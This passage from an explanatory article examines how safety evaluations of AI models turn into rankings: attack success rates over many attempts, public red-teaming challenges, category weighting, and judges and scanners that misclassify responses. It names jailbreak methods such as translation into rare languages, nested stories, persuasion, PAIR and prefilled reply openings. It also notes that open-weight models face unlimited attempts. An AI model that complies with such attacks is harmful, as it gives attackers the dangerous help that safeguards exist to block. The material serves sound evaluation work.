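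The same caution applies to the other rows, where the scenario counts differ by one or two. An error in the July tests shows how large the noise can be. Anthropic disclosed in September that the July runs labelled "without thinking" for its Claude 5 models had used a form of thinking. The July card therefore contains two runs of Opus 5 under similar settings, and without safeguards the attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios in one and 8 in the other. The July reversal between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also disappeared in September, when the counts were 5 and 11, respectively.

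That second change has another possible cause. In the September tests, a filter passed many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in place of the newer one. For Fable 5.1, every successful coding attack came through the older model. The September figures therefore describe the multi-model product that customers use, although readers of a model ranking would expect each figure to describe a single model.

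In the fourth row, attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 5 when every attempt was counted. That gap disappeared when counting scenarios broken at least once, because 200 attempts were enough to break nearly all of them. An any-of-K rate stops distinguishing models once K is large enough for all of them to fail in nearly every scenario.

Some rankings depend much less on the number of attempts. In a benchmark of attacks collected from public competitions, Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, while at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time. The any-of-K rate can't fall as K rises, so Opus 5 has the lower rate at every number of attempts up to 15. The ratio between the two rates still changes. Sol's rate was about 15 times Opus 5's at one attempt (3.1% versus 0.2%) and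 ten times at 15 attempts (20.0% versus 2.0%).

### A rate per chat

Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a public red-teaming challenge in March and April 2025. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models, and about 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan ranked the models by the number of successful attacks divided by the number of chats. The rates ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

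Participants also broke every model on every behaviour, so all 22 models would tie at 100% on an any-of-K rate over the whole challenge. Gray Swan's table therefore shows how much work it took to break each model, but doesn't show whether a determined crowd could do it.

Ranking the models by number of breaks would give yet another order, because some models received far fewer chats than others. OpenAI's o3 had the fewest breaks, 349, but it joined late and received only 13,958 chats, so it ranks sixth by rate. An anonymous model called Orion had fewer breaks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking (1,640 against 1,918), but its rate was almost three times as high.

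A rate per chat also depends on when people stop. The main leaderboard counted unique breaks, so participants had little reason to repeat a success and probably moved on to harder targets. Suppose one behaviour takes two chats to break and another takes 198. Two breaks in 200 chats give a rate of 1%, although the two behaviours' one-try success rates average about 25%. If participants did this, the published rates mostly reflect the hardest behaviours.

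The chance that one attempt succeeds also depends on which attacks are tried and what counts as success. In a later competition, Gray Swan recorded 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.5 had a one-try rate of 4.7%, about nine times as high. The chart used attacks that The Decoder describes as very strong, while the competition included everything participants tried, even their failed experiments. The competition also scored an attack as successful only if the model hid the harmful action from the user.

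### "Worst-case defender success rate"

Since March 2026, OpenAI has used a jailbreak test in which simulated attackers adapt over several turns of conversation. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says it reports the "worst-case defender success rate". The defender is the model, and it succeeds when its response complies with OpenAI's policies. The short description does not specify which cases the worst is chosen from, or how many there are.

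The most natural reading of a "worst-case" score is that a request counts as defended only if the model withstands every attempt at it. The score would then be 100% minus the any-of-K rate, and a score of 90% would mean that one request in ten failed at least once. But "worst" could also refer to the most effective attack strategy overall. Suppose one strategy always breaks the first half of the requests and only those, while another always breaks only the second half. The model withstands each strategy on 50% of the requests, so its worst-case score would be 50% on this reading. On the first reading it would be zero, because every request fails under one of the two strategies.

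A reader also can't compare the score with other developers' scores without knowing the number of attempts. Model Y would score 99% with one attempt per request and 37% with 100. Comparisons between OpenAI's own models are more reliable if every model faced the same attackers with the same budget.

In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers publish about prompt injection. It found that Anthropic reported results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta published no such results. OpenAI has since moved towards Anthropic's practice by reporting how often attacks succeed within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra.

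### Persistent attackers and ordinary users

Attackers can try again, and often they need only one success. Someone who wants to steal one company's files or get one set of instructions for a weapon loses little by failing 99 times, so Y is far more useful to them than X. Willison reads the Opus 4.5 figures this way and argues that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will eventually get through.

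Ordinary users mostly ask once. If a million people each send one request, X will produce about 20,000 failures and Y about 10,000, whatever their any-of-100 rates. OpenAI's estimates of harmful output in typical traffic also count one try per request. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI took real conversations and regenerated the last reply with the new model, which gave one try per conversation under ordinary conditions.

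Some attackers spread their attempts over many targets, so the division between attackers and ordinary users is too simple. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each inbox behaves like a separate request, the sender can expect to succeed against 20 of them if they use X and 10 if they use Y. An attacker who needs only one victim also does better against X, because with 100 inboxes the chance of at least one success is 87% for X and 63% for Y. When every attempt goes to a new, randomly chosen request, how risk is spread across requests doesn't matter, and the model with the lower one-try rate is safer for any number of attempts.

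Anthropic also points out that its tests are generous to the attacker. A real attacker usually doesn't know the exact system under attack and can't practise on it, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. A small model shows how much detection can help. Suppose a provider catches and blocks an attacker after any failed attempt with probability q. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is then

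p ÷ [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]

If q is 5%, an attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding against Y, far below the 63% for 100 attempts with no risk of being blocked but still much higher than the 2% for X. Y becomes safer than X only if the provider blocks the attacker after about half of all failed attempts. For a model with downloadable weights, q is zero because the attacker can run it privately, as often as time and money allow. The any-of-K rate at a large K therefore deserves more weight for open models than for models that a company hosts and monitors.

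How risk is spread also affects repairs. A developer who sends every request to X once will find all of its faults and can try to fix them. In the same test, Y will fail on 1% of the requests, and on a mostly different 1% if the test is repeated. Y has no short list of faults to fix, so the developer would have to lower its risk on every request or add a safeguard outside the model.

### Plotting failures against attempts

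No single K suits every threat, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of requests that fail against the number of attempts. As with severity thresholds, the choice of K can change which of two models looks safer only if their curves cross. If they do, a reader can decide whether a likely attacker would make more or fewer attempts than the number at which they cross.

Evaluators who already make many attempts at each request can draw this curve without further testing. If c of n attempts at a request failed, the estimated chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

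1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Averaging over the requests gives one point on the curve. The formula assumes that the order of the attempts doesn't matter, which is doubtful when an attacker learns along the way.

Anthropic's computer-use results for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are detailed enough to apply the formula. Against Fable, attacks succeeded once in 200 attempts in each of two scenarios. Against Opus, they succeeded five times in 200 attempts in one scenario. The formula estimates that ten attempts per scenario would break 0.7% of scenarios for Fable and 1.6% for Opus. Fable's rate stays lower through 96 attempts, but Opus's is lower from 97 on, and at 200 attempts the rates are 14% for Fable and 7% for Opus. Seven successful attacks are far too few to trust this crossing, but the calculation shows that the two published columns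 are the ends of one curve for each model.

The number of attempts is only one measure of the resources an attack uses. Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluators to report the number of separate searches, the rule for stopping, and any calls to other models that help the attack, since two methods that each produce five responses can use very different amounts of computing. They recommend testing unmodified requests with the same settings and number of responses as the attack, alongside a single-attempt baseline. Otherwise, readers can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of trying again. They also advise against relying only on tests with the model's randomness switched off, because people normally use models with it on.

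Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to state, when they design a test, which attackers, requests and conditions its attack success rate is meant to represent. The papers they reviewed often defined this rate ambiguously, and the published code often left out its calculation. Readers can seldom correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless the evaluators logged the outcome of each attempt. The researchers had to run their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

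## Which prompts and harm categories count, and how much?

A failure rate is an average over requests, whatever the number of attempts, so it depends on which requests the evaluators chose and how much each kind counts. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gave four models difficult prompts in nine categories of disallowed content and reported the share of replies in each category that broke no policy. OpenAI did not combine the nine scores or publish the last three rows below, which come from applying three simple rules to its figures.

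| Category (% of replies that pass) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 95.5 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Harassment | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Extremism | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Hate | 80.8 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| Self-harm | 92.6 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| Violence | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
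| Sexual content | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Mean of the nine | 89.3 | **93.7** | 93.6 | 91.8 |
| Worst category | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | **82.2** |
| Categories won outright | 0 | 2 | **4** | 2 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest mean, GPT-5.5 has the best result in its worst category, and GPT-5.4 wins the most categories.

None of these leads is secure. GPT-5.2's lead on the mean is 0.1 points, and it depends on how OpenAI divided the categories. If "violence" and "violent illicit behavior" were combined into one category and their scores averaged, GPT-5.4 would lead by 94.0 to 93.8.

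All four models do worst on harassment, so the worst-category rule compares them only on that score and leaves out the other eight. They may do worst there only because OpenAI's harassment prompts are harder than the rest.

The number of categories a model wins depends on which other models are in the table. Head to head, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each win four categories and tie on extremism. GPT-5.4 has more wins than GPT-5.2 in the table only because GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.2 in two categories that GPT-5.2 would otherwise win, by 0.4 and 1.2 points.

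OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.4 and says most of the declines are not statistically significant. It traced GPT-5.5's hate score to requests to translate offensive text, which do not violate its policies. With a perfect hate score, GPT-5.5 would still rank third by mean, at 93.2, but it would tie with GPT-5.4 at three wins each.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do at least as well as GPT-5.1 in all nine categories, so no weighting of the categories would put GPT-5.1 ahead of either.

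### Choosing the weights

Most overall scores are weighted averages:

overall failure rate = sum over categories of (weight × failure rate in the category)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose a test covers insults and weapons. Model M fails on 2% of the insult prompts and 5% of the weapons prompts, and model N fails on 4% and 1%. The test has 900 insult prompts and 100 weapons prompts, but among real requests of these two kinds, only one in 1,000 is about weapons.

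| Weighting | M | N | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each category equally | 3.5% | 2.5% | N |
| Each test prompt equally | 2.3% | 3.7% | M |
| By real traffic | 2.0% | 4.0% | M |
| By traffic and severity (harm per 1,000 requests, in insults) | 70 | 50 | N |

If evaluators weight all categories equally, the result depends on how finely someone divided them, as with violence in OpenAI's table. If they weight all prompts equally, it depends on how many prompts of each kind they happened to write. Weighting by traffic estimates how often users will see a failure, but it gives weapons almost no weight because people rarely ask about them.

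The last row corrects for this by counting one weapons failure as 1,000 insults. Someone has to choose that number, and the ranking here depends on it, because N does less harm only if a weapons failure is worse than about 500 insults. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) accordingly treats safety benchmarking as a normative process that connects values to outcomes in the world.

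Changing the category weights overturns some rankings much more easily than others. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.4 overtakes GPT-5.2 on the weighted mean once sexual content involving minors counts more than about 1.6 times as much as each other category, a weighting many people would accept. Raising the weight of harassment alone puts GPT-5.5 first only when harassment counts more than 15 times as much as each other category, or about two thirds of the total weight.

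### Leading in every category and trailing overall

If two models answer the same prompts, the one that does better in every category also does better overall, however the categories are weighted. This is not necessarily true if the models receive different mixes of requests, as they might when each is measured on requests from its own users.

| Requests | P's failures | Q's failures |
|---|---|---|
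| Everyday | 5 of 500 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Risky | 100 of 500 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| All | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

P fails less often than Q on both kinds of request, yet its overall failure rate is more than twice Q's because half of P's requests were risky, compared with a tenth of Q's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. With Q's mix of requests, P's failure rate would have been 2.9%.

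If both models would do the same job, P is the better choice. The overall rates correctly describe how often each product failed, but part of the difference between them comes from the users.

The paradox can arise whenever evaluators don't control the mix. Companies face this problem when they compare incident rates from two live products, as do organisers of public red-teaming contests, where participants decide which behaviours to attack on which model. The paradox can also arise when a test drops the questions that a model declines, because each model is then scored on a different set.

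### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the harassment cases in the table, about 320 times the 0.056% of ordinary conversation turns that OpenAI expected to be potential violations of the same policy. Both figures can be right, because the table covers only difficult harassment cases, while most ordinary turns presumably have nothing to do with harassment.

To convert between the violation rate on the test and the rate in ordinary traffic, we would need to know how often ordinary users send requests as difficult as the test cases, and how often GPT-5.5 fails on everything else. If all the violations in ordinary traffic came from turns as difficult as the test, about one turn in 320 would have to be that difficult. But such turns could be much rarer if most violations come from milder requests.

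OpenAI warns that the error rates on the hard prompts don't represent average traffic, so someone who used the 17.8% to predict complaints from ordinary users would expect far too many. A school can learn very little from the 0.056% about what happens when a pupil tries to get insults about a classmate, because such attempts are a tiny part of the traffic behind the estimate. That estimate also depends on an automatic labeler, whose false alarms matter more when true violations are this rare.

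The hard prompts may also make newer models look safer than they are. OpenAI built the test around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. Suppose two models each fail on a different 1% of requests. A test made up only of the first model's failures would give that model a score of zero and the second a perfect score, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's selection was surely less extreme, but it still favours any model whose failures were not used to build the test.

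The two kinds of test may rank GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differently. GPT-5.5 did better on the hard harassment prompts, scoring 82.2% to GPT-5.4's 79.0%. But OpenAI estimated in the GPT-5.4 card that 99.9534% of that model's outputs on ordinary traffic would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 0.047% would violate it, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 0.056%.

These estimates only weakly suggest a reversal. OpenAI based the GPT-5.4 estimate on conversations with GPT-5.2 and the GPT-5.5 estimate on conversations with GPT-5.4, so the mix of requests may differ. OpenAI also calls the method experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. When OpenAI regenerated replies with GPT-5.4, the resulting rates differed from those in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

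### AILuminate

Some benchmarks do publish a single overall result. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, and the overall score is the share of all 12,000 responses that violate the standard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Because every hazard has the same number of prompts, weighting by prompt and weighting by category give the same score.

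The score does not weight violations by severity. A response that helps someone make nerve gas and medical advice without a disclaimer each count as one violation. A chatbot that failed on 120 weapons prompts and nothing else would score 1%, the same as one that left out 120 disclaimers. A buyer would see the difference only in the separate grades that MLCommons gives for each hazard.

The grades compare a chatbot's violation rate with that of a reference system.

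| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% of responses or less |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

MLCommons sets its reference rates using the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Both overall and for each hazard, it uses the failure rate of whichever model did worse. This can produce an overall grade that matches none of the hazard grades. Suppose there were only two hazards, and one reference model failed on 1% of the prompts for the first and 3% for the second, while the other did the reverse. The reference rate would be 3% for each hazard but only 2% overall. A chatbot that failed on 3.5% of the prompts for each hazard would be graded Good on both, at about 1.2 times the reference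 rate, but Fair overall, at 1.75 times.

A chatbot's grade can also fall when the chatbot hasn't changed, because the reference rate drops as small open models improve. MLCommons still lists the same scale for version 1.0 of the safety test. The prompts are artificial, so an AILuminate score doesn't estimate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use.

### HELM Safety

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a leaderboard from Stanford University, scores models on five benchmarks, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer, and takes the plain mean. Stanford AIMS Lab's pages on the benchmarks list 100 items for *SimpleSafetyTests*, 400 for *HarmBench*, 450 for *XSTest*, 995 for *Anthropic Red Team* and 999 for *BBQ*. One *SimpleSafetyTests* prompt therefore moves the mean about ten times as much as one *BBQ* question.

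The November 2025 scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The last two rows are recalculated from these rounded scores, using the item counts from the leaderboard's next version.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
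| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Published mean | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Weighted by number of items | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Mean without HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Weighting by items does not change the order of the models, including the two weaker ones, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4. The choice of benchmarks matters more. The six models' HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while on each of the other four benchmarks the best and worst scores differ by at most 0.08. HarmBench therefore has nearly all of the influence on the ranking, despite having only a fifth of the weight. Without it, GPT-5 and Claude tie, and Gemini is less than 0.01 behind. Gemini wins two benchmarks outright, more than any other model, but its HarmBench score keeps it out of first place.

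Giving each benchmark equal weight still weights the risks unequally. According to Kaiyom and colleagues, four of the five benchmarks cover violence, but only two cover deception.

A second HELM leaderboard, AIR-Bench, takes its risk categories from company policies and regulations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.93 to 0.90 on average. But Claude was ahead in two of the four categories and level in a third. GPT-5's lead came entirely from "system and operational risks", where it scored 0.98 to Claude's 0.81. Claude would lead if that category counted less than about 40% as much as each of the others.

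HELM's rules are unlikely to change now. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* states that the project stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, measures how chatbots affect the people who use them. It tested ten models on 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and reports that the rankings shifted with the benchmark, the age of the simulated user and the weighting. The models were 38.6 points apart in avoiding harmful behaviour but only 15.9 points apart in showing helpful behaviour, so a plain average of the two scores would mostly reflect differences in avoiding harm.

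### From multiple choice to open questions

Evaluators can change a ranking by changing how models must answer, even if the questions and weights stay the same. In BBQ, the bias test in HELM Safety, models get a passage about people from different social groups and answer a question about it, such as which of two men fleeing a bombing planted the bomb. Sometimes the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the correct reply is that nobody can tell. HELM runs BBQ as multiple choice.

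*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on 60 BBQ questions, with and without the answer options. The share of unbiased answers was 94.3% with the options and 99.2% without them. Removing the options also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 6.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 100% |
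| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 99.2% |

GPT-5.2 rises from last place to a tie for third. Each model gave 120 answers in each format, so the remaining gap of 2.5 points is the difference between three failures and none. A benchmark on which all models score this close to 100% would barely influence an average like HELM's.

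An earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a larger change, from 83% to 99.2%. The October version of the paper supersedes that account and raises the multiple-choice score by 11 points, more than twice the remaining gap between the formats.

It is also unclear how much of that gap comes from the models' behaviour. A program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while another model judged the open ones. A generally lenient judge should have raised the scores of open answers on every test, but on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower. Gringras notes that the judge could still have been lenient on particular tests, since each had its own grading instructions.

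On 70 questions about sycophancy in Gringras's paper, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% when the questions were multiple choice, while Opus led by 75% to 60% when they were open-ended. But on a larger set of 500 multiple-choice questions in the same paper, Opus led by 49.0% to 42.5%. The reversal may therefore depend as much on the choice of those 70 questions as on the format.

Software built around a model can change the format without the evaluator noticing. In one common design, called map-reduce, a model splits a task into parts, answers each part separately and then combines the answers. Gringras found that the separate parts rarely included the answer options. Under this design, Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% on the 500 sycophancy questions and from first place to third, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The missing options probably don't fully explain these changes, because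 the final step still had the full question. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model.

Gringras estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably a single score combining four safety tests would distinguish the models. The earlier account gave a reliability of 0 and called reporting the tests separately "a mathematical necessity". The revised estimate is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. These data no longer show that a combined score is worthless, but they give little reason to rely on one.

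## How do a judge's mistakes change the order of models?

However evaluators choose their prompts and weights, a judge still has to decide which responses are failures. Judges miss some failures and wrongly flag some acceptable responses, and both mistakes go into the published figure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula. On average,

measured failure rate = sensitivity × true failure rate + false positive rate × (1 − true failure rate)

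The first part is the failures that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. For the judge described near the start, these made up 6.3 and 13.3 percentage points of the measured failure rate of 19.6%.

### Equal mistakes shrink the gap

If a judge has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate on two models, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

measured gap = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true gap

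That judge, with its 76% sensitivity and 14.5% false positive rate, would shrink a true gap of ten points to about six. It would not reverse the order on average, because it is more likely to flag a failure than an acceptable response. A judge equally likely to flag either would give every model the same score, and one more likely to flag acceptable responses would reverse the order of every pair.

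Chance is more likely to reverse the order of two models when the gap between their measured failure rates is smaller. Suppose one model fails on 0.5% of requests and another on 1%, and an evaluator collects 1,000 responses from each. A perfect judge would count fewer failures for the worse model about 7% of the time. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 3% on both models would do so about 28% of the time, because about 30 false alarms per model obscure a difference of about five failures.

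### Unequal mistakes can reverse the order

Now suppose that the judge raises more false alarms on the safer model, U, than on the other, V.

| | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.5% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 1% |
| Failures caught per 1,000 responses | 4.5 | 9 |
| False alarms per 1,000 responses | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Measured failure rate | 3.4% | 1.9% |

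U's true failure rate is half of V's, but its measured rate is almost twice V's. The judge is right about 97% of U's responses and 99% of V's, so a check of its overall accuracy would raise little concern. U would still have a higher measured failure rate than V if the judge's false positive rate on U were only 1.5%, half a percentage point higher than on V.

When failures are rare, differences in sensitivity matter much less than differences in the false positive rate, because the judge has few failures to miss and many acceptable responses it could wrongly flag. If the judge caught only 45% of V's failures, V's measured rate would fall by less than half a point, to 1.4%.

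Unequal mistakes also matter when failures are common. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge misses more failures on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. Evaluators therefore need to know both error rates for each model.

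### Why a judge may treat models differently

Models respond to attacks in different ways, and some of these responses mislead judges. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) found in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that Claude 2.1 sometimes replied with what looked like a list of instructions but had only placeholders where the steps should be. GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave such replies 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, and a rule-based judge also counted them as successful attacks. These mistakes were rare with other models, so they mainly counted against Claude 2.1, which appeared to be the best protected model in the study.

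*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal in the order of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
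|---|---|---|
| According to the answer key | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| According to Mistral Large | 30.1% | 17.4% |
| According to Gemma 4 | 33.3% | 21.8% |

Both judges put the models in the wrong order. Each wrongly flagged about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers, but only 1–3% of Qwen's. Favouritism towards a related model can't explain this, since the Gemma 4 judge also marked down Gemma 3. Some of the false alarms may be fair criticism, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. But a reader who treated the judges' scores as a measure of accuracy would still have picked the wrong model.

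A judge can do worse than chance on one model's outputs. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses to harmful requests from four open models. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses to unmodified requests, the HarmBench benchmark's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger of two Gemma models. The 45% accuracy means the judge flagged Llama's harmless responses more often than its harmful ones.

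The paper concludes that judges are barely better than a coin flip, but its sample was unusually hard. People labelled only responses that another judge had flagged, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, were harmful. (The text puts the harmful share at 78%, which appears to be the harmless share.) The HarmBench judge would surely be right more often on a full set of responses. The difference between the two models is more relevant here, and it may not be the same on a full set either.

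### Seven Claude models under two judges

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case from the study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the order of two Claude models reverses. The attacker supplied the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. The original table covers seven Claude models, and several of the others also change places. The ranks below run from the lowest attack success rate to the highest.

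| Model | GPT-4 judge | Rule-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 16% (1st) | 42% (4th) |
| Claude 2.0 | 30% (2nd) | 70% (6th) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34% (3rd) | 30% (2nd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% (4th) | 40% (3rd) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% (5th) | 24% (1st) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64% (5th) | 60% (5th) |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 72% (7th) | 76% (7th) |

Claude 3 Haiku looks much less safe than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the GPT-4 judge but safer under the rule-based one. Switching judges reverses the order of nine of the 21 pairs of models. The rule-based judge's rate is 40 points lower than GPT-4's for Haiku and 40 points higher for Claude 2.0, so neither judge is consistently stricter.

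The reversal between Haiku and 3.5 Sonnet appears in two of the five versions of the attack in that table, both of which supplied only the opening words. In two others, which added instructions, both judges rated Haiku worse, and in the last the two models tied under GPT-4. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 50 requests, so the rule-based judge's preference for Haiku depends on about eight of them and could be due to chance. GPT-4's preference for 3.5 Sonnet depends on about 14, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

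The table has no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was right. The rule-based judge looks for refusal phrases, so it would probably pass a reply that complied and then added a refusal or warning. Agreement between the judges wouldn't show that they were right either. Both misjudged Claude 2.1's placeholders, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports requests on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

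### When a response neither refuses nor helps

Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to all eight jailbreak methods they studied. The first counted a response as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases, whatever else was in it. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third, the model Qwen3-30B, used a written rubric to judge whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. It counted a response with nothing relevant to the request as a refusal.

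The table shows three of the methods, ranked among all eight by success rate, and the unmodified requests.

| Method | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% (1st) | 62.7% (1st) | 2.7% (8th) |
| DeepInception (a nested science-fiction story) | 66.0% (4th) | 0% (8th) | 37.3% (2nd) |
| Persuasion | 62.0% (7th) | 6.7% (5th) | 52.7% (1st) |
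| Unmodified requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

For the translation attack, Nguyen and colleagues translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and translated the responses back into English. They read the 50 responses that a scoring program had selected from one model, Vicuna. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request. For instance, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, it returned a garbled version of the request and no letter. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it gives an attacker nothing beyond their own request. Under the rubric, translated requests worked less often than unmodified ones.

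The phrase search and the rubric disagree partly because they define success differently. The search for refusal phrases measures how often a model avoids certain words, while the rubric measures how often it gives specific and convincing help. An evaluator might care about either, but only the second is close to what most readers mean by a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the rubric judge against independent human labels, so its percentages may also be wrong. Still, the 31 translations leave little doubt that the phrase search badly overrated this attack.

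These reversals are also between attacks. The overall order of the models was the same under every judge, although the average attack success rate ranged from 20% to 68%. But a test that used only PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, could have reversed the order of two models, depending on the judge. The classifier gave Llama 2 a higher failure rate than Vicuna (60% against 44%), while the rubric gave it a much lower one (8% against 34%). With 50 requests per model, the classifier's 16-point gap may be due to chance.

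### Automated scanners

Companies also use automated scanners, which send a model many known attacks and report how often each kind succeeds. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested the judges inside Garak, a widely used open-source scanner. Most of these judges follow fixed rules, such as searching for particular words. Garak's judges and Grok 4.1 both judged about 23,000 responses from three models. They disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories and on more than half in six, including 97% in a category called "misleading".

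Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 independently judge the responses in the 22 categories to see whether Garak's judges or Grok was right more often. Garak's judges matched GPT-5.2's verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of a sample of 200 responses. Garak's rules still did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing every rule with a model would make some results worse.

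Erez and colleagues say reported success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They calculated this range from the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. They treated every disagreement as if it could move the rate in the same direction, but misses and false alarms partly cancel out, so most rates would move less.

The study doesn't show that Garak ranks models in the wrong order. How often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed depended mostly on the kind of attack and was similar for all three models. If both error rates were also similar across models, the judges' mistakes would mostly shrink the gaps between models. But similar overall agreement doesn't guarantee similar error rates, as the example with 46% and 60% shows. Comparing one model's Garak score with another model's score from a different scanner is riskier, because the judges' error rates may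 be very different.

### Many responses multiply false alarms

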